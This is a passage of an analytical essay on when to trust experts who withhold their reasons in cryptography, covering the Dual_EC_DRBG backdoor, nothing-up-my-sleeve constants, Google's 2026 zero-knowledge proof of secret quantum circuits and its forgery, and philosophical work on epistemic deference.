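Richard George, the NSA official who had reconstructed the history of DES from the agency's files, defended the generator in a talk that May. He said the NSA had wanted it in the standard for its own use, and had expected everyone else to avoid it because it was ugly and slow. This is hard to reconcile with the reported payment, which would have been pointless unless others were going to use the generator. The NSA has never admitted to keeping e, and nobody has published it, so the case for a deliberate backdoor is strong but circumstantial.

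NIST began advising against the generator as soon as the 2013 reports appeared (Route Fifty, *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door*, 2013), and removed it from its draft revised standard in April 2014. It also asked its outside advisory body, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to examine how it wrote cryptographic standards. The committee consulted a panel of experts that included Ronald Rivest, and concluded in July 2014 that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could still take the NSA's advice but also assess it, and reject it when necessary.

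Kelsey's drafts from about 2004 show how badly NIST needed the NSA's help. In a passage on the generator's security, he wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from, among others, "one of the NSA guys". The National Bureau of Standards had been in the same position with DES thirty years earlier, and was lucky that the S-boxes proved sound.

### What outsiders could see beforehand

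By the end of 2007, an attentive outsider already had good reason to treat Dual_EC_DRBG differently from SHA and Skipjack, although most of the evidence against it came out only in 2013 and 2014.

| | SHA's rotation | Skipjack | Dual_EC_DRBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room to hide a secret | 31 possible rotations | The whole design, until 1998 | A constant of about 256 bits |
| Publicly known way to plant one | None | No practical one | Yes, and it takes one multiplication |
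| Could users make their own choice? | They could use both versions together | No | Yes, but they lost federal certification |
| What an honest explanation would have given away | An attack on hash functions | Classified design methods | Nothing |

The rotation in SHA-1 could not have concealed a private key like e, because a 32-bit word can rotate by only 31 different amounts and anybody could have tried them all. The NSA might still have known of an attack on the new version. A worried user could have published two fingerprints of each document, one from each version. A forger would then have needed a pair of messages that collided in both, which is at least as hard as finding a collision in the stronger one.

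Skipjack is the least comfortable case because, before 1998, the public could not look for a backdoor and the reviewers could not have ruled one out. The government had an open way of reading Clipper traffic, which made a secret one less necessary. But the escrow agencies would have kept records of each request, which an intelligence agency might have preferred to avoid. It was reasonable to refuse to use Skipjack in 1993, even though the cipher turned out to be good.

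A backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG was clearly possible, because a secret number linked its constants P and Q, and whoever made them could easily have kept that number. That alone does not prove bad faith, since a careless designer might have produced Q in the same way and thrown the number away.

The rules about replacing the constants P and Q were more telling. NIST added an appendix to the standard explaining how users could generate their own, but recommended against it. Another paragraph denied certification to anyone who did, so a company that wanted to sell certified products to the government had to use the NSA's points. Kelsey recalled that the NSA had said it would be reasonable to let people generate their own, and that it wanted to be able to certify existing devices that used the original pair. Bernstein and colleagues point out that NIST could have met this need by keeping the NSA's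 Q as an option and recommending a new one to everyone else.

The NSA's silence about Q is much harder to excuse than its silence about the DES S-boxes, because random S-boxes would have been weak, while a random Q is as good as any other. In 1976, critics proposed combining random choices from several organisations. This was a bad idea for the S-boxes but would have been ideal for Q, since nobody could then have known e. The NSA had no secret design knowledge to protect in Q, so unless it was using the original point, it would have lost nothing by replacing it with one that everyone could trust.

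Dual_EC_DRBG also had no advantages to offset the risk. It was about a thousand times slower than the other three generators in the same standard, and its output was worse. Anyone who knew they were using it could avoid it without losing anything. But most RSA Security customers who accepted the default settings did not know, so the warning signs that experts could see in 2007 did little to help them.

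### Constants from a public rule

A designer can avoid this kind of suspicion by deriving constants from a rule that other people can check, as the NSA did for SHA. The first of SHA's four additive constants is 5A827999 in hexadecimal (1,518,500,249 in decimal), which is the whole-number part of 2^30 × √2. The other three come from the square roots of 3, 5 and 10 in the same way. The NSA did not choose the digits of √2, so it would be hard to hide a secret in them. Cryptographers call such constants "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers".

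To show that a point Q on a curve was not specially chosen, a designer usually publishes a short text, called a seed, puts it through a hash function, and uses the result as Q's horizontal coordinate. About half of all values do not correspond to a point, in which case the designer moves on to the next one by a fixed rule. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and a cheat who wanted a particular Q would have to find a seed that hashed to it, which a good hash function makes infeasible. Brown and Vanstone described this remedy in their patent application. The appendix to NIST's standard set out a similar procedure for users who made their own points, but the NSA's points came with no seed.

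Checkable rules also leave some room for manipulation, because a designer who can choose between several natural-looking rules can try them all and keep the one whose result they like best. SHA's constants, for example, use the square roots of 2, 3, 5 and 10, although the next prime after 5 is 7. There is probably an innocent reason for using 10.

In 2014 Bernstein, Lange and others showed how much freedom a designer has in choosing the constants that define an elliptic curve. The designer can start from π, e, √2 or the cosine of 1, pick one of several respectable hash functions, and write the digits in various orders. Each choice is easy to defend, but together they allow more than a million combinations. Bernstein and his colleagues used this freedom to produce official-looking curves whose constants contained the hexadecimal string BADA55. A saboteur who knew of a weakness affecting one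 curve in a million could have used the same freedom to find a weak curve, then published an apparently innocent derivation.

Unexplained seeds have the same problem. The NSA supplied NIST's standard curves, including the ones that Dual_EC_DRBG uses, with seeds that anyone can check but whose origin nobody has explained. The published calculation would look the same even if the agency had tried many seeds before choosing these.

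Trying many seeds helps a saboteur who can recognise a weak constant by examining it. It would not have helped anyone rig Dual_EC_DRBG, because the saboteur would have needed to know e, and generating Q with a hash function leaves e unknown no matter how many seeds are tried.

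## Google's unpublished quantum circuits, 2026

Users could have checked the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG if the NSA had published how it made them. In March 2026 a team led by Google Quantum AI, the company's quantum computing laboratory, tried to let outsiders check a design without publishing it. The team had found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with far fewer resources than earlier methods needed. It kept the method secret but published a mathematical proof that it had one.

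Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the same one-way calculation as Dual_EC_DRBG, with a number k as the private key and the point kP as the public key. A quantum computer could recover k from kP with an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994, but it would have to be far larger than any that exists. Engineers measure size in logical qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, which are protected against errors and each built from hundreds of less reliable physical qubits. The record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits, according to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*.

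Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that breaking a 256-bit key would take 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Toffoli gates, which flip one bit if two others are both 1, account for most of the running time. The best earlier designs needed more than 2,200 logical qubits and about 200 million gates, or 1,100 logical qubits and more than 100 billion gates.

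The new attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate, and would take roughly 20 minutes on a scaled-up version of Google's hardware. A thief who did half the calculation in advance could finish 9 to 12 minutes after seeing a public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so some payments could be stolen before they were recorded.

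### Why the team withheld the circuits

Google's researchers had published full details of their earlier methods for breaking RSA. Craig Gidney, who found the new method in about mid-2025, expected to do the same. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that he met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". He thought it possible, though unlikely, that a machine able to run the attack would exist within years. Some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time, and publication could then help attackers more than defenders.

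The team also saw a danger in saying nothing, because people who overestimate the resources an attack requires will put off preparing for it. But publishing an estimate without proof could also do harm. A cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, so a false alarm can be a form of attack. As a compromise, the team published the estimates with a proof and kept the circuits secret.

Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, that they had "engaged with the U.S. government", but they did not say what officials had advised. They urged other research teams to follow their example. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a major cryptocurrency, and Dan Boneh, a cryptographer at Stanford, also co-wrote the paper.

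Unlike Admiral Inman in 1979, Google's team could explain its reasons for secrecy openly, so anyone could dispute them without seeing a circuit.

### Proving knowledge without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers developed the idea in the mid-1980s. A small example uses remainders after division by 23, as Williamson's key exchange did. The prover has a secret exponent, 7, and has published the remainder of 5^7, which is 17. The prover wants to show that they know the exponent without revealing it.

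1. The prover picks a random number, say 9, and sends the remainder of 5^9, which is 11.
2. The checker tosses a coin. On heads, they ask for the random number. On tails, they ask for the random number plus the secret.
3. On heads, the prover answers 9, and the checker confirms that 5^9 leaves 11. On tails, the prover answers 16, and the checker confirms that 5^16 leaves the same remainder as 11 × 17, which is 3.

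(If the sum is 22 or more, the prover subtracts 22, which does not affect the check.)

Anyone who could answer both questions could subtract one answer from the other to get the secret (16 − 9 = 7). Someone who doesn't know the secret can therefore prepare for only one question, and fails half the time. Their chance of surviving 20 rounds is about one in a million. The checker learns nothing about the secret, because either answer on its own is a random number.

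The prover can also produce a proof alone by replacing the coin tosses with a hash of their own messages. They cannot control the output of a good hash function, so anyone can check the result later. But a cheat working alone can retry as often as they like, so a one-in-a-million chance of success is no longer low enough.

### The proof step by step

Google's unpublished circuits add two points on secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. A circuit is a list of operations to perform on qubits. Most of the gates in Shor's algorithm are used to add points. The algorithm does 28 additions, each of which adds a point from a table to a running total. The table look-ups take another 3 × 2^16 Toffoli gates per addition. If one addition takes 2.7 million gates, the whole attack takes 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million. Google rounded this up to 90 million.

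Adding points is ordinary arithmetic. A quantum computer would do it for an enormous number of inputs at once, but an ordinary computer can test the same circuit on one input at a time. Google ran these tests inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This is software that imitates a processor, runs a public program on a secret input, and produces a proof that it ran the program correctly. The run goes like this:

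1. The program reads the secret circuit and publishes its hash, which ties the proof to one particular file.
2. It feeds the circuit's own bytes into a random-number generator and uses the output to make 9,024 test inputs.
3. It runs the circuit on every input and stops if any answer is wrong.
4. It counts the qubits and gates and confirms that they are within limits that Google has made public. One circuit uses at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million.
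5. The virtual machine turns its record of the run into a short proof.

Deriving the test inputs from the circuit itself prevents Google from choosing easy ones. A cheat could still alter a bad circuit slightly and try again with new inputs, much as a saboteur could try many seeds for an elliptic curve. But a circuit that fails on more than 1 percent of inputs has at most a 0.99^9024 chance, or about 2^-130, of passing all 9,024 tests, so no one could make enough attempts to succeed.

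The proof does not rule out mistakes on the remaining 1 percent of inputs, though Shor's algorithm can tolerate those mistakes. The proof also reveals a little about the design, such as its use of tables, but every recent design has used them.

### What outsiders still had to take on trust

*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* (2026), which the cryptography firm Symbolic Software published in response within days, lists what the proof does not cover. The proof verifies one addition, while the resources needed for the full attack are calculated from published formulas. The firm wanted a fuller account of how errors build up over 28 additions, but these errors probably matter little. Even if each addition went wrong for 1 percent of values, about three quarters of values would come through all 28 correctly, and an attacker might have to repeat a 20-minute calculation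 a few times. The figure of 500,000 physical qubits is less certain, because it assumes that engineers can keep errors to one in a thousand operations on a machine far larger than any they have built.

The firm complained more broadly that outsiders could confirm a claim Google had chosen but could not check the design for mistakes or improve it. The firm trusted Google's team, but worried that less scrupulous people might use the same method once it became normal.

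Symbolic Software nevertheless advised all its clients to design new systems with post-quantum cryptography, which resists known quantum attacks. Adopting it too early would waste some effort on larger keys and signatures, but waiting too long could let attackers forge signatures and read messages they had recorded years earlier. The advice is sensible and doesn't depend much on whether Google's figures are exactly right.

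### The forged proof

On 2 April, a contributor to the pqc-forum thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026) called the proof arguably stronger than peer review for this type of claim. About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, which presents a proof of a circuit that appears better than both of Google's by every measure. The circuit would not work on a quantum computer. Its proof was accepted because Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had exploited two mistakes in the program that Google's proof used to check circuits.

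The first let him hide gates from the count. For each operation in the circuit, the program looked up its type twice, once to count it and once to carry it out. To save time, it did not check that the type was one of the 18 valid ones. Ryan found invalid type numbers that made the program skip the counting but still carry out the operation. His circuit performed almost six million Toffoli gates, but the program reported none.

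The second let him erase bits, which a quantum circuit cannot simply do because operations on qubits have to be reversible. A Toffoli gate is reversible as long as it acts on three different qubits, but the program did not check that they were different. If all three are the same qubit, the gate replaces q with q XOR (q AND q), which is always 0. Ryan could then write ordinary computer logic.

His first working version still needed 1,288 qubits, 113 more than the smaller of Google's circuits. He had no bugs left to use, so he spent the rest of the project on legitimate optimisation and reduced the count to 1,164.

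The forgery passed Google's own verification, and nobody could have told it from a genuine proof by examining it. Its claim to use no Toffoli gates was absurd, but Ryan could have reported any number, including a believable one. Google's original proof therefore showed only that the team had either a good circuit or a trick like Ryan's, and readers still had to rely on the researchers' reputation until Google fixed the faults and issued new proofs for the same circuits. Trail of Bits said the scientific claims were unaffected, but warned that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to compilers, programming languages and proof systems.

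Google deserves some credit for how quickly Ryan, an outsider, broke its checking program. It had published the program with good documentation, and Ryan, who took less than three weeks, said this was the only reason he could find the bugs. The five experts who reviewed Skipjack in 1993, by contrast, had used tests that the public could not repeat.

### Schrottenloher's circuits

At the beginning of June, about two months after Google's paper, a researcher at the French institute Inria published circuits of his own. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, gives these figures for one point addition:

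| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

His versions use about 1.5 percent more qubits and roughly 10 percent fewer gates. He tested them on 10,000 random inputs and released the code. He said only that he was following the earlier practice of making such results reproducible, and did not dispute Google's reasons for secrecy.

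Schrottenloher's main idea concerns division, the most demanding part of adding points. The circuit has to divide one number by another modulo a 256-bit prime. Circuits usually do this with a version of Euclid's algorithm, which reduces a pair of numbers step by step. A quantum circuit can't discard its intermediate results, so it has to store many of them. His circuit runs Euclid's algorithm once, records only which steps it took, and then repeats those steps on other numbers.

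Dividing 6 by 3 modulo 7 shows how this works. The first calculation starts with 7 and 3. Subtracting 3 from 7 gives 4, and halving twice gives 2 and then 1, so the recorded steps are "subtract, halve, halve". The second calculation applies the same steps to 0 and 6. Subtracting 6 from 0 gives −6, which equals 1 modulo 7. Half of 1 is 4, because 4 + 4 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, and half of 4 is 2, so 6 divided by 3 is 2. The method works because the recorded steps turn 3 into 1 (7 counts as 0), so they divide any other number by 3 too.

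For a 256-bit prime, the record takes about 540 qubits and replaying it requires two more 256-bit numbers, for a total of about 1,055 qubits before overheads.

Schrottenloher took this idea from an earlier paper by members of Google's team, so his work is not entirely independent of theirs. But anyone can check it without relying on Google or on the proof. Symbolic Software had asked for this kind of reproduction in April.

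### Gidney's argument for publishing

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher on the day the preprint appeared, and admitted that Google's team had not expected the secret to last the year. A few months before announcing the circuits, they had published the multiplication technique behind them in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Anyone who read both papers could put the two together. (Bischoff writes that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days, but Ryan's forgery did not reveal it, and Gidney puts the time at almost exactly two months.)

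He thinks such secrets would fail even without a slip like this, for three reasons. Announcing a hidden solution attracts attention, and quantum computing is such a small field that this could increase the number of people working on the problem a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find, because nobody has to worry that it is impossible. Criminals and governments can also learn from a proof whom to threaten for the answer, which would matter a great deal once quantum computers could run the attack. He concludes, "We should just publish openly."

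Schrottenloher's success is good evidence that the earlier paper gave the secret away. It is weaker evidence for the other reasons, because it does not show how long a better-guarded circuit would have stayed secret.

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest to improve circuits like Google's, which Drake helped to organise. More than a hundred people took part, using AI agents. By 26 July their best circuit used 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates. The contest's task was somewhat easier than Google's, because one of the two points was an ordinary known value. A version adapted for Shor's algorithm needed 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates, still fewer of each than either of Google's circuits. This version failed on about 0.2 percent of inputs, so it would almost certainly not have passed Google's 9,024 tests, but an attacker could tolerate that failure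 rate.

A task like this suits AI systems because a program can score every attempt. EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization* compares the checking program to a reward function, the score an AI system learns to increase. Ivezic (2026), in *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound*, reports an open circuit with 893 qubits that stays within Google's gate limit. In October, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, used language models to find a new, more efficient design for the division step.

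Secrecy clearly did not delay competitors for long. It is hard to say whether it sped up their work, because open publication would also have attracted competitors and let them start from Google's circuit.

### The comparison with 1940

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, raised the case for withholding before Google's announcement, in a December 2025 blog post titled *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*. He recalled the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who estimated in March 1940 how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need and sent the result through military channels instead of publishing it. A year earlier, Frisch and Lise Meitner had explained nuclear fission in *Nature*. Aaronson predicted that people who estimate the resources needed for quantum attacks would eventually stop publishing too, and said that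 for all anyone knew they already had.

A reader objected that an organisation able to build such a quantum computer would hardly need help programming it. This is mostly right, since Schrottenloher needed only two months. But a better circuit lets a smaller machine carry out the attack, so an attacker who already had the circuit could strike earlier than one who still had to find it.

When Aaronson learned of Google's plan, he thought of Frisch and Peierls again. The cryptographers and security experts he most respected disagreed strongly. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he reports their view that the field has decades of experience with such questions and "the answer is that you publish". They thought it would be all the better if publication frightened people still using vulnerable systems. Aaronson also doubted that Google's approach would help much, because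 other groups might soon find a small circuit once they knew one existed.

The 1940 case is a poor comparison for Google's decision. Frisch and Peierls kept their estimate secret because it would have told an enemy government that a bomb was worth attempting, and the public could have done little with the warning. Google published its estimate because defenders can act on it by changing their cryptography. Following the 1940 precedent would have meant hiding the estimate along with the circuits, leaving defenders with older, more reassuring figures.

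The secrecy would also have had to last a long time to be of much use. Google aims to finish replacing its own vulnerable cryptography by 2029, and a draft American standard would allow others to keep using such cryptography until 2035. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoin in an old format that exposes their public keys, and some of these may never be safe, because owners who have lost their private keys cannot move the coins.

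If a team announced nothing and had not already published its key idea, it might keep such a circuit secret for years, as IBM's designers did with the attack they knew in 1974. But today's users would then have no more warning than the makers of FEAL had.

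## When withheld expert reasons deserve deference

Experts who withheld their reasons were right about the DES S-boxes and about the flaw in SHA. They almost certainly deceived their users over Dual_EC_DRBG. The cases compare like this:

| Case | Claim | Withheld | Gain if people wrongly believed it | What outsiders could check | Outcome | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES S-boxes | The tables are sound | Most of the design reasons and the attack behind them | Large for the NSA, if it had a backdoor | The tables, but not their purpose | They resisted the secret attack | About 16 years |
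| DES key | 56 bits are enough | The NSA's push for 48 | Large for the NSA | All the arithmetic | Enough for the forecast period, then broken | None |
| GCHQ's public-key work | None until 1997 | The whole discovery | Only credit | The mathematics, and some of the dates | Almost certainly true | 3 to 6 years |
| NSA warnings about research | Publication will do serious harm | The evidence of harm | Large for the NSA | The legal claims | Partly right, but the known harm was small | Not measurable |
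| Skipjack | The cipher is sound | The design, until 1998 | Large, if it had a backdoor | Five reviewers' verdict | No practical attack on the full cipher | Unknown |
| SHA | The first version has a flaw | The flaw | Little | That the change left little room for a trick | True | About 3 years |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | The constants are safe to use | How the NSA made them | Large | That a backdoor was possible | Almost certainly a backdoor | None |
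| Google's circuits | Small circuits exist | The circuits | Some prestige | A proof, after Google repaired it | True | About 2 months from the announcement |

In 2004 Schneier used two of these cases to estimate how far the NSA was ahead of everyone else. He counted two decades for DES and four years for SHA, slightly more than the table does, and suggested that the public was perhaps "just a couple of years behind". Google's two months seem to continue the trend toward shorter gaps.

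The evidence for a trend is poor, though. In order of discovery, the leads were about six years for Ellis's idea, three for Cocks's method, 16 for differential cryptanalysis, three for SHA and one for Google's circuits, so the longest is in the middle. The holders were also different organisations with different kinds of secret, and Google's team had already published half of theirs. Google's lead is counted from mid-2025, when Gidney found his method, and would be two months if counted from the announcement. SHA's lead has to be counted from the announcement because the NSA has not said when it found the flaw.

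Recent leads would look short even if agencies were as far ahead as ever, because any long leads on recent discoveries have not ended yet. A secret discovered in 1994 with a 16-year lead would have become public in 2010, too late for Schneier's essay to include it. As of 2026, nobody can have observed a 16-year lead on anything discovered after 2010.

### Which secrets come out

Counting the known cases doesn't show how often experts' secret claims are true, because true and false claims may become public at different rates. Suppose experts make 100 secret claims, of which 60 are true. If half of the true claims and a tenth of the false ones eventually become public, people know of 30 true claims and 4 false ones, so 88 percent of the known claims are true. If instead a tenth of the true claims and half of the false ones become public, people know of 6 true claims and 20 false ones, so only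 23 percent of the known claims are true, even though the experts are just as reliable.

Both biases are plausible. Organisations like to publicise their successes once the secret has lost its value, as GCHQ did in 1997. Leakers and journalists look for scandals, which is how the strongest evidence about Dual_EC_DRBG came out.

How well outsiders can check an agency's claim also depends on the type of claim. If the agency says it knows of a secret attack, an outsider can prove it right by finding the attack. If the agency is bluffing, there is no attack to find, and the bluff may never be exposed. If the agency says a cipher has no weakness, an outsider can prove it wrong by finding one, but failed attempts can't fully prove it right. The public record is therefore biased toward confirming claims of secret knowledge and refuting claims of safety.

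An outsider who can't rely on averages has to judge the particular expert and claim. For example, an official at an American bank in late 1977 must decide whether to protect the bank's transfers with DES. She can do arithmetic and has read the proceedings of both workshops, but she can't break ciphers.

### Believing without having the reasons

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that it can be rational to believe something without having any evidence for it. A layperson only needs good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for believing it. Hardwig believed in relativity, for example, although he couldn't read the books and articles that support it. Even scientists depend on each other in this way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. Someone who insisted on checking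 everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

The bank official has reasons of the kind Hardwig describes. IBM's long analysis and the NSA's reputation give her good reason to think that the designers knew what they were doing.

But Hardwig also says a layperson may refuse to defer on suspecting that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He thinks these suspicions matter less between experts, because they can detect a colleague's bias by testing the colleague's arguments. Withholding the reasons removes that safeguard. Diffie, Hellman and Morris knew far more about ciphers than the official did, but they too were laypeople about the purpose of the S-boxes. The official could not count on other experts to catch a dishonest one, so the NSA's interest in reading other people's messages should have worried her more than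 an ordinary scientist's bias would.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, thinks experts should act as advisers, who offer their word as one piece of evidence among others and can answer questions about it. In her example, a cancer specialist correctly tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The specialist has not seen the test results and is only repeating what a reliable colleague told her. Lackey accepts that the specialist may know the diagnosis is correct, but thinks the specialist should not assert it as an expert because she couldn't respond if the patient challenged it.

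The National Bureau of Standards was in much the same position when it endorsed the S-boxes, because it relied on the NSA and could not answer the critics itself. IBM's Tuchman could have answered them but had agreed not to. The official would have found better advisers among the critics, who clearly explained the danger of the short key, but some of them also recommended random S-boxes. The ability to explain a claim is a good sign of expertise when everyone is free to explain, but in 1977 the people who knew most about the S-boxes were not.

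### Evidence about the expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts' competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice usually can't judge experts' arguments directly, but Goldman suggests watching how well each expert answers the other. If one rebuts every point and the other keeps failing to reply, the first probably knows more. This test would have misled the official about the S-boxes. When David Kahn asked why IBM had not chosen the tables at random, Tuchman had an excellent answer but was not allowed to give it.

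Agreement is also worth less than it seems. DES had the support of IBM, the NSA, the bureau and a Senate committee. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Write X for the first expert and Y for the second. The weight of Y's agreement is

P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is false)

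Suppose the bureau would have followed the NSA 95 percent of the time, whether or not the tables hid a backdoor. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.95 = 1, and the bureau's endorsement adds no evidence to the NSA's. Goldman calls someone like this a "non-discriminating reflector". The Senate committee was also one on this question, because it repeated the NSA's certification. The Bell Labs reviewers looked for weaknesses themselves, so their failure to find a backdoor was slight evidence that there wasn't one.

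To show how much interests can matter, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 percent had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Suppose both groups tested equally good drugs and the non-profit reports were always right. The companies would then have approved at least 33 of every 38 bad drugs, so their approval would multiply the odds that a drug was good by at most 38/33, or about 1.15. The companies may have tested better drugs, which would make their approval stronger evidence. Still, approval from an interested party can be nearly worthless as evidence, even if nobody doubts the party's competence.

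Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Judging whether an expert was right normally takes expertise, but he points out that a claim can be beyond a novice at one time and obvious later. Few people can predict a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see it. Vindication works similarly, though checking Coppersmith's account takes more effort than seeing an eclipse.

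In 1977 the official had no such record for the NSA, because the agency made hardly any public claims. By 2006 a user of Dual_EC_DRBG had one, but it was misleading. The S-boxes, SHA and Skipjack were good evidence that the agency was competent, but much weaker evidence that it would be honest about a constant it could use as a backdoor.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that the kinds of evidence Goldman describes can reliably lead a layperson to a better-justified judgment. The official's experience partly supports this. The arguments would have misled her about the S-boxes, most of those who agreed were repeating others, and there was no track record. But she had good evidence about the NSA's interests, and from it she could tell which of the agency's claims to be careful with.

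### Replacing one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski defends a much stronger kind of deference. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) summarises her view that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons, not be added to them. This is justified if the person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out themselves.

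Zagzebski's main argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an expert is right more often than I am. If I weigh the expert's view against my own, I will sometimes overrule it, and on those occasions I will do worse on average than if I had agreed. Lackey describes an experiment that Zagzebski uses to support this. A light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red otherwise, and subjects predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time. People try to match the pattern by choosing green 75 percent of the time, so they are right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

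An official deciding whether to trust the designers' withheld reasons should have deferred to them on the DES S-boxes but not on the key length. Neil Sloane of Bell Labs found the S-boxes' regularity unacceptable, and an official who gave his objection enough weight would have preferred random tables, which were far worse. But she could calculate for herself that a wealthy attacker would be able to try every possible key.

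Lackey objects that Raz's argument supports deference only if no other policy is better, and that several are. One is to follow the expert except when you know the expert is wrong. She also asks how a person who has set aside all their own reasons could notice that an authority had said something absurd. And if they later stop trusting the authority, they will have little evidence of their own, because they saw no need to collect any.

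Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replies that laypeople often feel certain because they know so little about the subject, so their certainty is a poor reason to overrule an expert. He defends a narrower rule, adapted from the philosophers Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann. The expert's opinion replaces the layperson's evidence only when that evidence falls within the expert's field and the layperson has no reason to think the expert has overlooked it. Evidence from outside the field still counts.

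The narrower rule fits 1977 much better. The official should have left the strange pattern in the fourth S-box to the cryptographers, because it was a question in their field and the NSA had considered it. She was free to use her own judgment on the price of chips and on who might want to read a bank's messages, because those questions were outside cryptography.

Lackey's later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, raises a harder problem. One of her cases, as Hexsel retells it, is a gynaecologist who used his medical authority to assault patients. If such a doctor says that what he is doing is standard practice, Zagzebski's principle seems to require the patient to believe him. Hexsel answers that the principle concerns what an expert believes. The doctor doesn't believe what he says, so his patient has not learned his opinion and has nothing to defer to.

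The answer saves the principle but makes it much less useful to someone facing withheld reasons. The NSA probably knew whether the S-boxes were sound, but the official had only its public statements and needed to know whether they matched what it believed. Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* argues that if a person has reason to accept an authority's belief, she would have had equal reason to accept the opposite belief had the authority held it. The official could therefore ask whether the NSA would have said so if it had believed the S-boxes were unsafe.

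### What silence is worth

The odds of a claim after new evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. A designer who has planted a backdoor will keep quiet about the design, and so will one who has built in a defence against a secret attack. If both are certain to keep quiet, the ratio is 1, and silence does not change the odds that the design has a backdoor rather than a defence.

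Silence does make a third possibility less likely, namely that the design is ordinary and the designer has nothing to hide. Suppose that of 100 ciphers, 80 are ordinary, 15 have a hidden defence and 5 have a backdoor. The designers of ordinary ciphers refuse to explain their designs one time in ten, and the other designers always refuse. The 28 unexplained ciphers are then 8 ordinary ones, 15 with a hidden defence and 5 with a backdoor. A refusal therefore raises the probability of a backdoor from 5 percent to about 18 percent, so the official was right to become more suspicious when IBM would not explain the tables.

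She should have become even more confident that there was a hidden defence, raising its probability from 15 percent to 54. Someone who never considers a hidden defence will compare 5 backdoors with 8 ordinary ciphers and put the chance of a backdoor at 38 percent. The numbers are invented, but some critics may have made this mistake. In 1977 it was hard to imagine an attack so powerful that explaining the defence would reveal the attack.

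A refusal to explain a design choice is evidence of a backdoor if an honest designer could explain it without revealing a secret, as with the constants of Dual_EC_DRBG. If nine in ten honest designers would explain such a constant and no saboteur would, a refusal multiplies the odds of a backdoor by ten.

Outsiders learn much more from a test that bad designs usually fail. Suppose every cipher deliberately hardened against a certain attack passes, and only 1 in 20 others do. Passing then multiplies the odds of deliberate hardening by 20, so odds of 1 to 4 become 5 to 1. Comparing the order of the DES S-boxes with random orders is such a test, because at most about 1 random order in 37 resists differential cryptanalysis as well as the actual one does. This figure somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because the pass mark was set at DES's own score. But outsiders could not run the test until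 the attack was public, and a careful saboteur's design could also pass it.

### Competence, honesty and interest

An expert's assurance that a design is sound is good evidence only if the expert would probably not have given it for a flawed one. To withhold it, the expert has to notice the flaw, which has probability c, and then refuse to vouch for the design, which has probability h. An expert who always vouches for sound designs will therefore vouch for a flawed one with probability 1 − c × h, so the assurance multiplies the odds of soundness by 1/(1 − c × h).

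| Chance of noticing a flaw (c) | Chance of then refusing to vouch (h) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 10 |
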